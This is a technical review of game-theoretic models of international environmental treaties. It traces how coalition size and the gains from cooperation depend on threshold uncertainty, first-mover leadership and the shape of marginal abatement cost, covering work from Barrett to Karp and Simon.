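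This example counts against both halves of the paradox. Benefits rise with total contribution, costs are convex, and a larger loss at stake increases the stable coalition from three members to twenty. However, the gains from cooperation depend on what states would do without a treaty. If X is 500, the treaty is worth 630.5 to each state if they would otherwise let the catastrophe happen, but nothing if each would have contributed 30 anyway, trusting the others to do the same.

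### An uncertain threshold

States rarely know where a threshold lies. Let F(Q) be the probability that a total contribution of Q is enough to avert the catastrophe, and suppose again that contributions bring no other benefit. If a state withdraws its contribution q, the probability of catastrophe rises by F(Q) − F(Q − q). The state stays if

[F(Q) − F(Q − q)] × X ≥ C(q)

If the threshold is known and the total just reaches it, the bracket equals 1, which gives the earlier condition. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, one state's contribution hardly changes the probability, so the state is tempted to leave even when X is very large. It may also prefer to cut its share slightly, so the same comparison has to hold for small cuts.

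If the threshold in Barrett's twenty-state example is equally likely to be anywhere between 590 and 610, each state must contribute 30.5 to rule out catastrophe. A state that cuts its last unit saves 29.5, after subtracting the ordinary benefit it gives up, but raises the probability of catastrophe by one in twenty. It will therefore contribute that unit only if X, its loss from catastrophe, is at least 20 × 29.5, or 590. If the range is 550 to 650, the last unit changes the probability by only one in a hundred, and X must be at least 3,150.

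| Where the threshold lies | Contribution per state that guarantees safety | Smallest loss X that makes safety worthwhile for all states together | Smallest loss X that stops each state from cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 30 | 50 | 421 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 30.5 | 55 | 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | 32.5 | 78 | 3,150 |

The joint requirement rises much more slowly because each unit reduces the risk for all twenty states, while the state that pays for it counts only the reduction in its own risk.

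Barrett's published figures for the last column are much higher once there is any uncertainty, at 8,703 for the narrow range and 9,923 for the wider one. They equal twenty times what a state saves by dropping to 1 unit, as if its departure added only a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. This appears to be a mistake for the narrow range, because a state that drops from 30.5 to 1 takes the total from 610 to 580.5, below every possible threshold, and catastrophe becomes certain. His conclusion that uncertainty can restore free-riding still holds, but a little uncertainty does far less harm than his table suggests.

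Later work fits this reading. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that laboratory groups nearly always avoided a known threshold. They later derived a dividing line between small and large uncertainty, and their laboratory groups behaved very differently on either side of it.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect if states care only about average outcomes, because they replace X with its expected value and the game is otherwise the same. But the climate threshold is uncertain. Barrett cites an estimate that the large polar ice sheets disappear at a carbon dioxide level between 350 and 550 parts per million. He suggests, tongue in cheek, that a machine programmed to cause a catastrophe at a precisely announced level of greenhouse gases would solve the problem.

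## 2006 to 2022: exact solutions of Barrett's 1994 model

Barrett found the large coalitions in his 1994 model by simulation. His formulas set no limit on how much a state can contribute, which is a problem when contributing means cutting emissions, because a state's emissions could then become negative.

Osmani and Tol's ten-state example, with γ equal to one sixth, shows how easily this happens. Cuts beyond a total of 100 bring no further benefit, so suppose that the ten states emit 100 in total, or 10 each. The five members of the stable coalition cut 9.7 each. If a sixth state joined, the formulas would have each member cut 10.9, which is more than it emits.

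### Two ways to keep emissions positive

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis solved the leadership version exactly in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2006), having noted in a 2002 draft that nobody had yet done so. They allowed only parameter values that keep every state's emissions above zero. With this restriction and more than four states, exactly one coalition size is stable, and it is two, three or four. Its members are almost as badly off as the members of any coalition could be.

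The restriction on parameters is severe. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, restate it as a limit on how steeply the damage from emissions can rise. In terms of Barrett's ratio γ, which compares how steeply costs rise with how steeply benefits fall, it requires

γ > (N − 4)/4

The restriction requires γ to be above 1.5 for ten states and above 24 for a hundred. With ten states, the gains from cooperation are then at least 29 percent of the fully cooperative payoff. Barrett's large coalitions formed where that figure was below 1 percent, so the restriction excludes the cases that produced them. The stable coalition reaches the limit of four members only when there are five states and γ is almost at its lower limit. With ten states, it has two or three.

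In *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements Revisited* (2006), Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph instead kept the full range of parameters and did not let any state's emissions fall below zero. Coalitions of any size, from two states to all of them, are then possible again, and the largest form where cooperation adds least.

The two papers disagree because of coalitions that never form. In the example with γ equal to one sixth, a coalition of six would have negative emissions, so Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis's restriction rules out the example. Under Rubio and Ulph's approach, the six would cut emissions only to zero. The sixth state would then lose 2.9 by joining, compared with 2.6 when emissions can go negative. It stays out in both cases, and the coalition of five remains stable.

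The earlier ten-state results for this model also give the same coalition sizes when recalculated with emissions stopped at zero. Negative emissions were a flaw in the simulations, but they didn't cause the large coalitions. The limit of four holds only where cooperation can add a lot, as the inverse link implies.

### The two forces in the leadership version

Exact solutions also helped explain why coalitions in this model stop growing at a particular size. Two forces affect a member's contribution.

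Members count each other's benefits, so in a coalition of n each unit counts n times, and members contribute more.

The coalition also moves first, knowing that outsiders will abate less when it abates more. If outsiders offset a share r of each extra unit the coalition abates, total abatement rises by only 1 − r, so members abate less than they would if outsiders did not respond.

Putting the two together, a member contributes until

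marginal cost = n × (1 − r) × one state's marginal benefit

An outsider contributes until its marginal cost equals its own marginal benefit. Members therefore contribute more than outsiders if n(1 − r) is above 1, and less if it is below 1. In Barrett's model,

r = (N − n)/(N − n + γN)

For Osmani and Tol's example, this gives:

| Members | Share of each unit that outsiders offset | Member's contribution as a multiple of an outsider's |
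|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.25 |

As the coalition grows, members have more partners to consider and there are fewer outsiders to make up for what they leave undone. The two forces cancel when n(1 − r) equals 1, which happens at a critical size of

N(1 + γ)/(1 + γN)

or 4.4 members in the example. At that size every state contributes exactly what it would without a treaty. Below it, the members are better off than the outsiders, because they have pushed part of the work onto them. Above it, the outsiders are better off.

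Near the critical size, a state still benefits from joining, because an outsider does about as badly as a member or worse. A little above that size, staying out becomes attractive. In the ten-state examples, the size of the stable coalition is always the first or second whole number above the critical size.

Diamantoudi and colleagues prove that a member's payoff is lowest at the critical size, where it equals the payoff with no treaty. Members of a stable coalition just above that size can therefore gain only a little from the treaty.

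The formula for the critical size also explains the inverse link between coalition size and the gains from cooperation. When γ is very small, the critical size is close to N, because outsiders offset nearly everything the coalition does until hardly any outsiders are left. But even without a treaty, states then do nearly everything worth doing. When γ is large, outsiders hardly respond, so the critical size is close to one and the treaty stays small, although cooperation would add a lot.

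Diamantoudi and colleagues credit Matthew McGinty's 2020 article *Leadership and Free-Riding* with first explaining the paradox through these two forces. McGinty separated them by comparing the leadership version with the simultaneous version for the same members. The simultaneous version has only the first force, so the difference between the two is the effect of moving first.

If two states form a coalition in Osmani and Tol's example, counting each other's benefits raises their contributions by 6.1 each above the no-treaty level, and moving first lowers them by 11.3. With five members, the increase is 7.2 and the reduction is 6.1. (These figures let emissions go below zero, as Barrett's formulas do.)

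The large coalitions form only if the coalition moves first. With the same formulas and simultaneous moves, the stable coalition has at most two members. The first-mover advantage is also hard to justify in practice, because the coalition must commit to doing less than it would want to do once the outsiders had chosen, and the outsiders must believe that it will keep that commitment.

### More general payoffs

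The earlier exact solutions used quadratic benefits and costs. In 2021, Finus and colleagues asked how much of what they showed remains true for a more general payoff. They also let states adapt, for example by building sea walls. Adaptation protects only the state that pays for it, while a cut in emissions helps everyone.

Without adaptation, outsiders always respond to a larger contribution by contributing less. For this case, Finus and colleagues proved that stable coalitions are at least as large when the coalition moves first as when all countries move simultaneously. For any given set of members, though, moving first lowers total contributions, benefits the members and hurts the outsiders. The larger coalition may therefore achieve no more than the smaller one, and the general proof doesn't show which achieves more.

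Adaptation can reverse the outsiders' response. Suppose other states cut their emissions more. A state then needs less protection and builds lower sea walls. With lower walls, it has more to gain from any further reduction in climate change, so it may decide to cut more as well. Whether it does depends on the sign of

Ψ = B_MM + (B_Ma)²/(D_aa − B_aa)

where B is the benefit, D is the cost of adaptation, M is total emission cuts and a is the state's own adaptation. The subscripts mark second derivatives. The first term is negative, because each further cut is worth less than the one before. The second term is positive and measures how strongly the need for cuts depends on adaptation. If it is large enough to make Ψ positive, states match each other's efforts.

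In this case, a coalition that moves first contributes more than it would with simultaneous moves, and every state is better off. If payoffs are also quadratic, large coalitions can be stable, including a coalition of all states.

Finus and colleagues then used extensive simulations to check how much the stable coalitions achieve. The paradox held in every case but one. The exception requires states to adapt more when emissions fall, so that cuts and adaptation complement each other. They searched the empirical literature and found only one claimed example of this, flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. They also found no good estimates of how strongly states respond to each other's cuts, so it isn't known whether Ψ is positive for any real problem.

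In some of the proofs, Finus and colleagues set all third derivatives to zero, which makes marginal cost a straight line, so those proofs do not cover convex or concave marginal cost. They needed quadratic payoffs to find the stable coalition sizes, and simulations to measure the gains. *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) later replaced the simulations with a full analytical treatment of Barrett's argument.

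### Emissions and abatement as separate choices

In the 2006 models, each state made a single choice, which could be either its emissions or its cuts. But a state can reduce its net emissions by emitting less or by cleaning up more of what it emits. Diamantoudi and colleagues (2022) let states choose both their emissions and their clean-up, which the paper calls abatement. A state's payoff is the benefit of its own emissions, minus the damage from the world's net emissions, minus the cost of its own abatement.

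They used general functions instead of quadratic ones, with the benefit of emitting rising ever more slowly and damage and abatement cost rising ever faster. The same two forces appear and again cancel at a critical coalition size. This size is larger than in a model without abatement and approaches the total number of states as the marginal cost of abatement becomes flat. Cheap abatement makes outsiders respond more strongly, so the coalition gains more from moving first.

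Separating production from abatement also removes most of the difficulty with negative emissions. If states could pollute less only by producing less, a large coalition would soon have to cut production to zero. With abatement available, they can keep producing and clean up the pollution.

In an example with ten states, Diamantoudi and colleagues keep the benefit and damage functions fixed and vary only the cost of abatement. Their parameters give the following results, in which δ is the slope of marginal abatement cost divided by the slope of marginal damage:

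| δ | Members | Gains from cooperation, as a share of the fully cooperative payoff | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement possible | 3 | – | – |
| 1.637 | 5 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 1.7% | 16% |
| Almost 0 | 10 | Almost 0 | 100% |

When δ is 0.6, each of the seven members emits 9.62 units and cleans up 9.46. An outsider emits slightly more, 9.67, and cleans up only 8.38. Total payoff is 2,837 without a treaty, 2,845 with the coalition of seven and 2,885 with full cooperation. Each member barely gains from the treaty, receiving 283.8 compared with 283.7 without one. Nearly all of the gain goes to the three outsiders.

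When abatement costs almost nothing, all ten states join the treaty, but each would clean up all its emissions without one. Diamantoudi and colleagues argue that this makes the "paradox" unsurprising. Cheap abatement weakens the temptation to free-ride, but it also leaves few emissions for a treaty to cut.

A large coalition could also form when abatement is expensive, if damage is high enough. In a later version of the paper, *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza show that such a coalition would need negative net emissions, which they consider impossible. They see climate change as a case of high damage and high abatement costs, and conclude that a coalition will need other tools, such as technology transfers or links to trade agreements.

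### Where the general proofs stop

These papers keep the original game's simplifying assumptions, such as identical states and a single coalition. In *Leadership of climate coalition cannot avert the crisis*, Sartzetakis identifies one assumption as critical, that a state considering leaving expects the other members to stay. Finus and McGinty (2015) allowed states to differ and found that some differences in costs and benefits reverse the paradox.

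The papers also assume that benefits level off as contributions grow and that costs are convex. Under these assumptions, Diamantoudi and colleagues' results on the critical size hold for a wide range of functions. But the critical size isn't the stable size, and they acknowledge that with general functions the smallest stable coalition could be close to the critical size or far above it. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out a second, larger stable coalition. They still conclude that any stable coalition will achieve little, arguing that the stable size and the critical size are closely linked.

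That conclusion depends on the two sizes being close, which they have shown only for quadratic functions. Even a gap of two members can matter a great deal. In the three-state example with linear benefits, outsiders don't respond to the coalition, so the critical size is one. But under the tie rule all three states join, and they achieve the full gains from cooperation.

Diamantoudi and colleagues mention Karp and Simon's results as an exception and attribute it to dropping the assumption of strictly convex costs. But a strictly convex cost curve, such as ⅔q^1.5, can have concave marginal cost. Diamantoudi and colleagues' assumptions allow such curves, so their general argument does not establish how far a stable coalition could exceed the critical size when marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate.

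## 2013: Karp and Simon show that the shape of marginal cost decides

Karp and Simon had already worked out in 2013 how large a coalition concave marginal cost can support when benefits are linear. They used the benefit from the three-state example, B(Q) = Q, but did not choose a specific cost formula. They assumed that marginal cost never falls and that it starts at 1 or less, so that a state acting alone has some reason to contribute. Because benefits are linear, the order of moves again makes no difference, and the joiner's gain depends only on the cost curve.

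### The two steps of joining

Karp and Simon split joining into two steps, although both happen at once in the game. In the first step, the newcomer raises its contribution from the outsider's level to that of the existing members, while the other states' contributions stay fixed. This makes the newcomer worse off, because the outsider's level was already best for a state that counts only its own benefit. In the second step, all n members, including the newcomer, raise their contributions to the level best for the enlarged coalition. This makes the newcomer better off, because the other members match every unit it adds.

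When the cost is q²/2, the fourth state contributes 1 as an outsider, while the three members contribute 3 each. If it joins, raising its own contribution from 1 to 3 adds 4 to its costs and 2 to its benefits, a loss of 2. All four states then go from 3 to 4, which adds 4 to its benefits and 3.5 to its costs, a gain of 0.5. Overall it loses 1.5 by joining, as before.

| State that joins | Loss from matching the members alone | Gain from the joint increase | Joiner's gain |
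|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4th | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5th | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 10th | 32 | 0.5 | −31.5 |

The loss grows with the square of the difference between the outsider's contribution and the members'. The gain stays constant, because on a straight marginal cost curve each new member raises everyone's contribution by one unit. A larger coalition is possible only if the cost curve shrinks the loss or enlarges the gain.

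### A formula for any cost curve

Let S(p) be the contribution at which marginal cost equals p. This is just the marginal cost curve read the other way round: pick a marginal cost and find the contribution that goes with it. A member of a coalition of n contributes S(n) and an outsider contributes S(1). Karp and Simon show that the joiner's gain is then

g(n) = ∫₁ⁿ S(p) dp − (n − 1) S(n − 1)

The integral measures what a state gains by having partners who match its contributions. When a member of a coalition of n contributes one more unit, the other n − 1 members do too, so it receives n units of benefit for the cost of one. It is like a firm that sells its output at a price of n, while an outsider is like a firm that sells at a price of 1. When the price rises slightly, a firm's profit rises by the price increase times its output. The integral is the sum of these profit gains as the price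 rises from 1 to n.

The other term, (n − 1)S(n − 1), is the total that the n − 1 existing members contribute if the state stays out. An outsider benefits from this total without contributing to it, so this is what a state gives up by joining. The remaining outsiders contribute the same amount whether or not the state joins, so their contributions cancel out and N does not appear in the formula.

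For the fourth state with cost q²/2, S(p) = p. The integral is 7.5 and the free benefit is 9, so the difference is again −1.5.

Dividing both terms of the formula by n − 1, the length of the interval from 1 to n, turns the integral into an average. A state therefore gains by becoming the nth member if the average of S between 1 and n is higher than S(n − 1), the amount each existing member already contributes.

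### Convex marginal cost allows two members

Karp and Simon's Proposition 1 is that no coalition of more than two states is stable if marginal cost is strictly convex. They prove it by drawing a tangent to the marginal cost curve and comparing triangles. The averages give the same result more simply.

If marginal cost rises ever faster, each further rise in p brings a smaller increase in contributions. S then rises ever more slowly.

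The second state compares the average of S between 1 and 2 with S(1). S rises over that range, so the average is higher and the second state joins.

The third state compares the average of S between 1 and 3 with S(2), the value at the midpoint. If the curve rises more and more slowly, it falls further below S(2) on the left of the midpoint than it rises above S(2) on the right. Its average is then less than S(2), so the third state loses by joining. If marginal cost is a straight line, the average equals S(2), and the third state joins only because of the tie rule.

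For the fourth and every later state, n − 1 lies above the midpoint of the interval. S(n − 1) is therefore higher than the midpoint value, which is at least as high as the average, so the state loses by joining whether marginal cost is convex or linear.

This makes the small-size result much more general than Barrett's examples, whose coalitions of three and two could have been due to his formulas. With linear benefits, the same sizes follow for every cost curve with straight or convex marginal cost, however steep. Cheaper technology doesn't make the coalition larger, as long as marginal cost stays convex.

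Getting a larger coalition requires changing something else in the model. Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues (2015), in *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*, compared five numerical climate models and found that in most of them stable coalitions could close much of the gap to full cooperation. But the regions in those models differ, and the coalitions depend on payments between members that offset the incentive to leave.

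The proposition fails without the condition that marginal cost starts at 1 or less. Suppose marginal cost is 5 + q. A coalition of five contributes nothing, because even the first unit costs as much as it is worth to the five together. If a sixth state joins, each member contributes 1 unit and gets a payoff of 0.5, compared with zero before. A seventh state would lose 4 by joining. The stable coalition therefore has six members, even though marginal cost is linear, as in the standard example.

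The constant-cost model from Barrett's 2003 book falls outside Proposition 1 in the same way, and both models produce the inverse link. With twenty states and marginal cost 5 + q, the gains from cooperation are 37.5 percent of the total benefit from full cooperation. If marginal cost starts at 15 instead, sixteen states join, but the gains are only 12.5 percent of that benefit. So a coalition can exceed three states either because marginal cost starts high, which leaves little to gain, or because the marginal cost curve bends.

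### How much concavity it takes

Any concave marginal cost curve will do for the third state, because S then rises ever faster and its average lies above its midpoint value. The fourth state is harder to win over. These are the joiner's gains for three cost functions introduced earlier:

| Cost function | Marginal cost | 2nd state | 3rd state | 4th state | Stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
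| q³/3 | convex | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 2 |
| q²/2 | straight line | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 |
| ⅔q^1.5 | concave | 1.33 | 0.67 | −6 | 3 |

With the concave curve, the third state no longer needs the tie rule to join, but the fourth loses four times as much by joining as it would with the straight line. Three members already contribute 9 units each on the concave curve, so an outsider gets 27 units free.

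If marginal cost is a power of a state's contribution q, the fourth state joins only when the exponent is below about 0.18. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in a state's contribution raises its marginal cost by only about half. Mild concavity spread evenly along the curve is therefore not enough to make the fourth state join, so it is too loose to say that concave marginal cost allows large coalitions. The curve has to bend sharply near the contribution that existing members make. Karp and Simon put the whole bend at one point.

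### A kinked cost curve with ten members

Suppose the aim is a stable coalition of ten. Marginal cost follows the old line, C′(q) = q, up to q = 9, which is what each of nine members would contribute. Beyond that point it becomes 64 times flatter:

C′(q) = 9 + (q − 9)/64 for q above 9

Marginal cost still never falls, so the cost curve is convex. But adding a tenth member now raises each member's contribution from 9 units to 73. A coalition of ten contributes until marginal cost reaches 10, which happens at q = 73 on the flatter stretch.

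As on the old curve, the tenth state loses 32 if it alone goes from 1 unit to 9 to match the members, because its costs rise by 40 and its benefits by 8. The joint increase that follows was worth 0.5 to it on the old curve. On the new curve, all ten states go from 9 units to 73, which raises the total by 640 units and the tenth state's own cost by 608, a gain of 32. The loss and the gain cancel, so g(10) = 0 and the tenth state joins under the tie rule.

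On the old line, the nth state loses (n − 2)²/2 by matching the members alone. A stretch that is K times flatter makes the joint increase worth K/2. The two are equal when K is (n − 2)², which gives the figure of 64 for ten members, and 324 for twenty.

Payoffs in a world of twenty states confirm that a tenth state does equally well by joining or staying out. With nine members, total contribution is 92 (81 from the members and 11 from the outsiders), and an outsider's payoff is 91.5. With ten members, the total is 740, and each member contributes 73 units at a cost of 648.5, so its payoff is also 91.5. An eleventh state would lose 544 by joining, so the coalition stops at ten.

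Members do well under this agreement, unlike in the constant-cost model, where their payoff was always less than 1. Without any agreement, each state gets 19.5. Outsiders still do far better than members, getting 739.5 each.

The cheaper stretch begins exactly where a coalition of nine stops, so no state uses it unless a tenth joins. Karp and Simon point out that the innovation has no effect on welfare if no agreement forms. The tenth state's decision matters so much because, if it leaves, the other nine go back from 73 units to 9.

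### Three members or ten

The kink leaves the curve unchanged up to q = 9, so a coalition of three is still stable. The model now has two stable sizes and doesn't predict which agreement will form.

A coalition of three also would not grow to ten by admitting one state at a time. The fourth state would lose 1.5 by joining, and the loss rises with each additional member, reaching 24 for the ninth. The tenth would lose nothing. Seven outsiders would therefore have to join together. A treaty could achieve this by requiring at least ten ratifications to take effect, much as in Barrett's treaties with increasing returns.

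There is a theoretical reason to expect the larger agreement. Thoron (1998), in *Formation of a Coalition-Proof Stable Cartel*, proved that the stable cartels of d'Aspremont and colleagues are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which each firm decides whether to cooperate. Thoron also showed that exactly one stable cartel remains if groups of firms can change their decisions together, as long as the new arrangement would itself hold. With the kinked curve, this test rules out the coalition of three, because seven outsiders who joined as a group would each go from 25.5 to 91.5, and none could then gain by leaving. But this assumes that seven governments can coordinate their accession, and the difficulty of such coordination is a large part of why treaties are hard to negotiate.

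Ten members out of twenty sounds like a great improvement on three. The share of gains achieved is less impressive:

| Cost curve, with twenty states | Coalition | Gain achieved | Possible gain | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 108 | 3,610 | 3% |
| Kinked at 9 units | 3 | 108 | 79,840 | 0.1% |
| Kinked at 9 units | 10 | 7,920 | 79,840 | 10% |

The coalition of ten achieves over seventy times as much as the coalition of three in absolute terms. But the flatter curve also makes full cooperation far more valuable. All twenty states together would contribute 713 units each, so a coalition whose members contribute 73 each misses most of the possible gain. Rauscher (2019) later made this a general objection in *Stable International Environmental Agreements: Large Coalitions that Achieve Little*.

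A stable coalition can achieve more if the kink in marginal cost is at a higher q. If marginal cost becomes 324 times flatter beyond q = 19, all twenty states can form a stable coalition that achieves the full gains from cooperation. Karp and Simon conclude that coalitions can be large even when the potential gains are large.

The kinked curves by themselves don't establish that. With the kink at 19, full cooperation brings a total benefit of 137,200, and costs use up nearly all of it. The gains from cooperation are 45 percent of the total benefit with the original straight line, 28 percent with the kink at 9, and 5 percent with the kink at 19. This share falls as the largest stable coalition grows from three to ten to twenty, as the inverse link predicts. Most of the contributions in the kinked examples come from the flat stretch, where each unit costs nearly as much as it is worth to all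 the members together. In that respect the kinked curve resembles Barrett's constant-cost model.

### The smallest cost reduction that works

The kink also lowers costs by more than is needed to keep ten states together. Contributing 73 units costs a member 2,664.5 with the old marginal cost line and 648.5 with the kinked one, a saving of 2,016. In Proposition 2, Karp and Simon work out the smallest saving that would be enough.

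Karp and Simon measure a cost reduction by the area between the old and new marginal cost curves, and they allow only reductions that don't raise marginal cost at any point. If the joiner's gain g(n) is negative on the old curve, the smallest reduction that keeps a coalition of at least n members together equals the joiner's loss, −g(n). For ten members on the straight line, it is 31.5.

The integral formula shows why. Let ε(p) be the extra amount a state contributes at marginal cost p after the reduction. The joiner's gain changes by

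∫₁ⁿ ε(p) dp − (n − 1) ε(n − 1)

Each unit of area adds at most one unit to the joiner's gain, so closing a gap of 31.5 takes an area of at least 31.5. An area of exactly 31.5 is enough only if the reduction leaves the existing members' contributions unchanged. If it leads nine members to contribute 10 units each instead of 9, an outsider receives nine more units free, and the gain from joining falls by nine.

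This explains why cheaper technology can help or harm a treaty. If it lowers the cost of the units that a state contributes only as a member, membership becomes cheaper and more states join. If it lowers the cost of the last unit that existing members contribute, they contribute more whether or not another state joins, which rewards staying out.

One curve that meets the requirement keeps marginal cost at 1 from q = 1 to q = 8.875, then climbs steeply to rejoin the old line at q = 9. Outsiders still contribute 1 unit, members of a coalition of nine contribute 9 and members of a coalition of ten contribute 10. Only the cost to members changes. Contributing 10 units now costs 18.5 instead of 50, a saving of 31.5, so the tenth state breaks even, but an eleventh would lose 8.5.

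In general, the proposition guarantees a coalition of at least n states, because more states may want to join once the nth does. If marginal cost was convex to begin with, the coalition has exactly n members. For other starting curves, it can take a slightly larger reduction to keep more states from joining.

Even the smallest necessary saving is large. On the straight line, it is (1 − 1/n)(1 − 3/n) of a member's original cost, or 63 percent for ten members, 81 percent for twenty and 96 percent for a hundred. Karp and Simon note that much smaller reductions could be enough if the innovation were allowed to raise marginal cost over part of the range, as can happen when a state switches between technologies. They also warn against treating the results as grounds for optimism, since suitable cost functions "might be difficult to design in practice".

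### Large coalitions with large gains

Under the reductions in Proposition 2, members don't have to contribute enormous amounts at a cost close to the benefit, so the gains from cooperation stay large. With twenty states, the same construction can support a coalition of ten or of all twenty.

| Cost curve | Stable coalitions | Gains from cooperation, as a share of total benefit | Share of gains achieved |
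|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 45% | 3% |
| Much flatter beyond 9 units | 3 or 10 | 28% | 0.1% or 10% |
| Much flatter beyond 19 units | 3 or 20 | 5% | 2% or 100% |
| Cheaper between 1 and 9 units | 3 or 10 | 53% | 11% or 38% |
| Cheaper between 1 and 19 units | 3 or 20 | 86% | 15% or 100% |

In the last row, all twenty states can form a stable coalition even though cooperation would add 86 percent of the total benefit at stake. This contradicts both the small-size result and the inverse link. The benefit is linear, the cost is convex and the rules of the game are the same as in the three-state example.

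The example is sensitive to small changes in marginal cost, though. Between 1 unit and nearly 19, marginal cost is exactly 1, which is also what each unit is worth to the state that contributes it. An outsider is therefore indifferent between contributing 1 unit and almost 19, and Karp and Simon assume that it contributes 1. If marginal cost on that stretch were slightly below 1, every state would contribute nearly 19 units without a treaty, and the gains from cooperation would fall from 342 per state to about 1.

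The contradiction still holds if marginal cost is clearly above 1. Suppose marginal cost follows the old line up to 1.5, stays there until q = 19, then jumps to 19 and rises with about one-eighteenth of the old line's slope. No state would contribute more than 1 unit on its own, and a coalition of all twenty is again stable (as is a coalition of two). Each of the twenty members contributes about 37 units, and the gains from cooperation are 47 percent of the total benefit. The percentage is almost the same with the straight line, where no more than three states join. The difference in coalition size therefore comes almost entirely from the shape of marginal cost rather than from how much cooperation is worth.

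In Proposition 4, Karp and Simon extended the result to benefits that level off as contributions grow. They showed that a suitable cost reduction exists in this case but did not find the smallest one.

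## 2013: cost curves made of several technologies, and concave benefits

Karp and Simon designed the curves in those examples so that each bend fell exactly where it would support a particular coalition. Smooth formulas can also give large coalitions. Karp and Sakamoto (2018) show in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* that when benefits are linear and marginal cost is a power of q, the coalition grows as the exponent falls towards zero, until every state joins.

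Members would have to contribute absurdly more than outsiders, though. An exponent of 0.18 brings in a fourth state, but each member then contributes over 2,000 times as much as an outsider. A coalition of ten needs an exponent of about 0.03, and each member would contribute more than 10³² times as much as an outsider. If concave marginal cost matters for real treaties, it has to come from something other than a smooth power curve. Karp and Simon suggest a mix of technologies.

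### Coal, gas and solar power

Karp and Simon adapted the example from work by Baker and Adu-Bonnah on energy research. Each state initially generates all its electricity from coal and emits one unit. Switching to gas cuts x units at a cost of a, and switching to solar cuts the whole unit at a cost of c. Benefits are again B(Q) = Q. Since a is larger than x and c is larger than 1, no state switches on its own.

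A state that has already switched to gas can go on to solar, which cuts a further 1 − x units for a further cost of c − a. Marginal cost is therefore a/x for the first x units. It then jumps to (c − a)/(1 − x) and stays flat up to the limit of one unit. (If a/x is above c, gas is a waste of money and the model is just the constant-cost one.)

Suppose gas cuts 0.4 units at a cost of 0.5, and solar cuts 1 unit at a cost of 6. The first 0.4 units then cost 1.25 per unit, and the remaining 0.6 cost 9.17 per unit.

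A coalition of n members counts each unit n times, so it uses gas once n reaches a/x and solar once n reaches (c − a)/(1 − x). The only possible sizes for a stable coalition are these two numbers rounded up, which here are two and ten.

| The nth state joins when | Joiner's gain | With x = 0.4, a = 0.5, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| its arrival makes gas worthwhile | nx − a | 0.3 for the 2nd |
| the others already use gas, and solar is still too expensive | x − a | −0.1 for the 3rd to 9th |
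| its arrival makes solar worthwhile | n − (n − 1)x − c | 0.4 for the 10th |
| the others already use solar | 1 − c | −5 from the 11th on |

The smaller coalition is always stable, but the larger one is stable only if n − (n − 1)x − c is zero or more. With ten members, each gets 10 − 6, or 4. If one left, the other nine would go back to gas and cut only 3.6 units in total, so the leaver would get 3.6.

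Without gas, the coalition of ten would not be stable. If one state left, the other nine would still find solar worthwhile, so the leaver would get 9 instead of 4. The stable coalition would then have six members. None of the ten uses gas, but having it available keeps them together. If one left, the other nine would switch to gas because it is cheaper, and the leaver would be worse off than if it had stayed.

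With twenty states, full cooperation means that every state uses solar, whether or not gas is available. The possible gain is 280 in both cases, or 70 percent of the total benefit.

| Technologies available | Stable coalition | Gain achieved | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and solar | 6 | 84 | 30% |
| Coal, gas and solar | 2 | 15 | 5% |
| Coal, gas and solar | 10 | 140 | 50% |

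Inventing gas power can therefore raise membership from six to ten without changing the gains from cooperation, or it can result in a treaty with only two members. Moving from two members to ten still requires eight states to join at the same time. But a state that joins too early loses only 0.1, compared with 24 for the ninth state on the kinked curve.

### Sensitivity to the price of solar

If solar costs 6.45 instead of 6, a coalition still needs ten members before it will use solar. Each member now gets 3.55 but would still get 3.6 by leaving, so the coalition of ten is no longer stable, and only the coalition of two is. If solar costs 6.6, the coalition needs eleven members to use solar. Each gets 4.4 and would get 4 by leaving, so a large agreement is stable again.

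This pattern repeats as c rises, because the result depends on rounding. In the first step of joining, the newcomer loses a − x by matching the gas users alone. In the second, the joint switch to solar brings it a gain between zero and 1 − x. The gain is largest when (c − a)/(1 − x) is just above a whole number, because rounding up then adds nearly a full member to the coalition. It shrinks to zero as the ratio approaches the next whole number.

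The larger agreement is stable when this gain is at least a − x. As c rises steadily, that happens for a fraction of values equal to

(1 − a)/(1 − x)

With x = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the fraction is 83 percent. If gas costs 0.9, the fraction falls to 17 percent, and if gas costs 1 or more, no solar agreement is stable at any price.

Small changes in how much gas reduces emissions can matter just as much. Suppose solar costs 6.35 and gas still costs 0.5. Ten states can form a stable solar agreement when gas reduces emissions by 0.40 units, none can at 0.41, and eleven can at 0.42. Karp and Simon call the dependence on parameters fragile.

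### Why cheaper gas helps the solar agreement

The cost of gas is the exception to this back-and-forth. Karp and Simon prove that if a solar agreement is stable at one cost of gas, some solar agreement is also stable at any lower cost above x. This is surprising because cheap gas seems to compete with solar.

When gas is cheaper, a coalition needs more members before switching to solar is worthwhile. More partners would then go back to gas if a member left. If solar costs 6.45, for example, reducing the cost of gas from 0.5 to 0.44 raises the required number of members from ten to eleven. A member of the coalition of eleven gets 4.55 and would get 4 by leaving, so the agreement is now stable.

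Karp and Simon's result is correct, but it comes from the size of the solar coalition, not from the reason they give. They argue that expensive gas requires a larger gas agreement, which gives outsiders more cuts to free-ride on. But a state that leaves the solar coalition free-rides on all its former partners, however few members a gas agreement would need.

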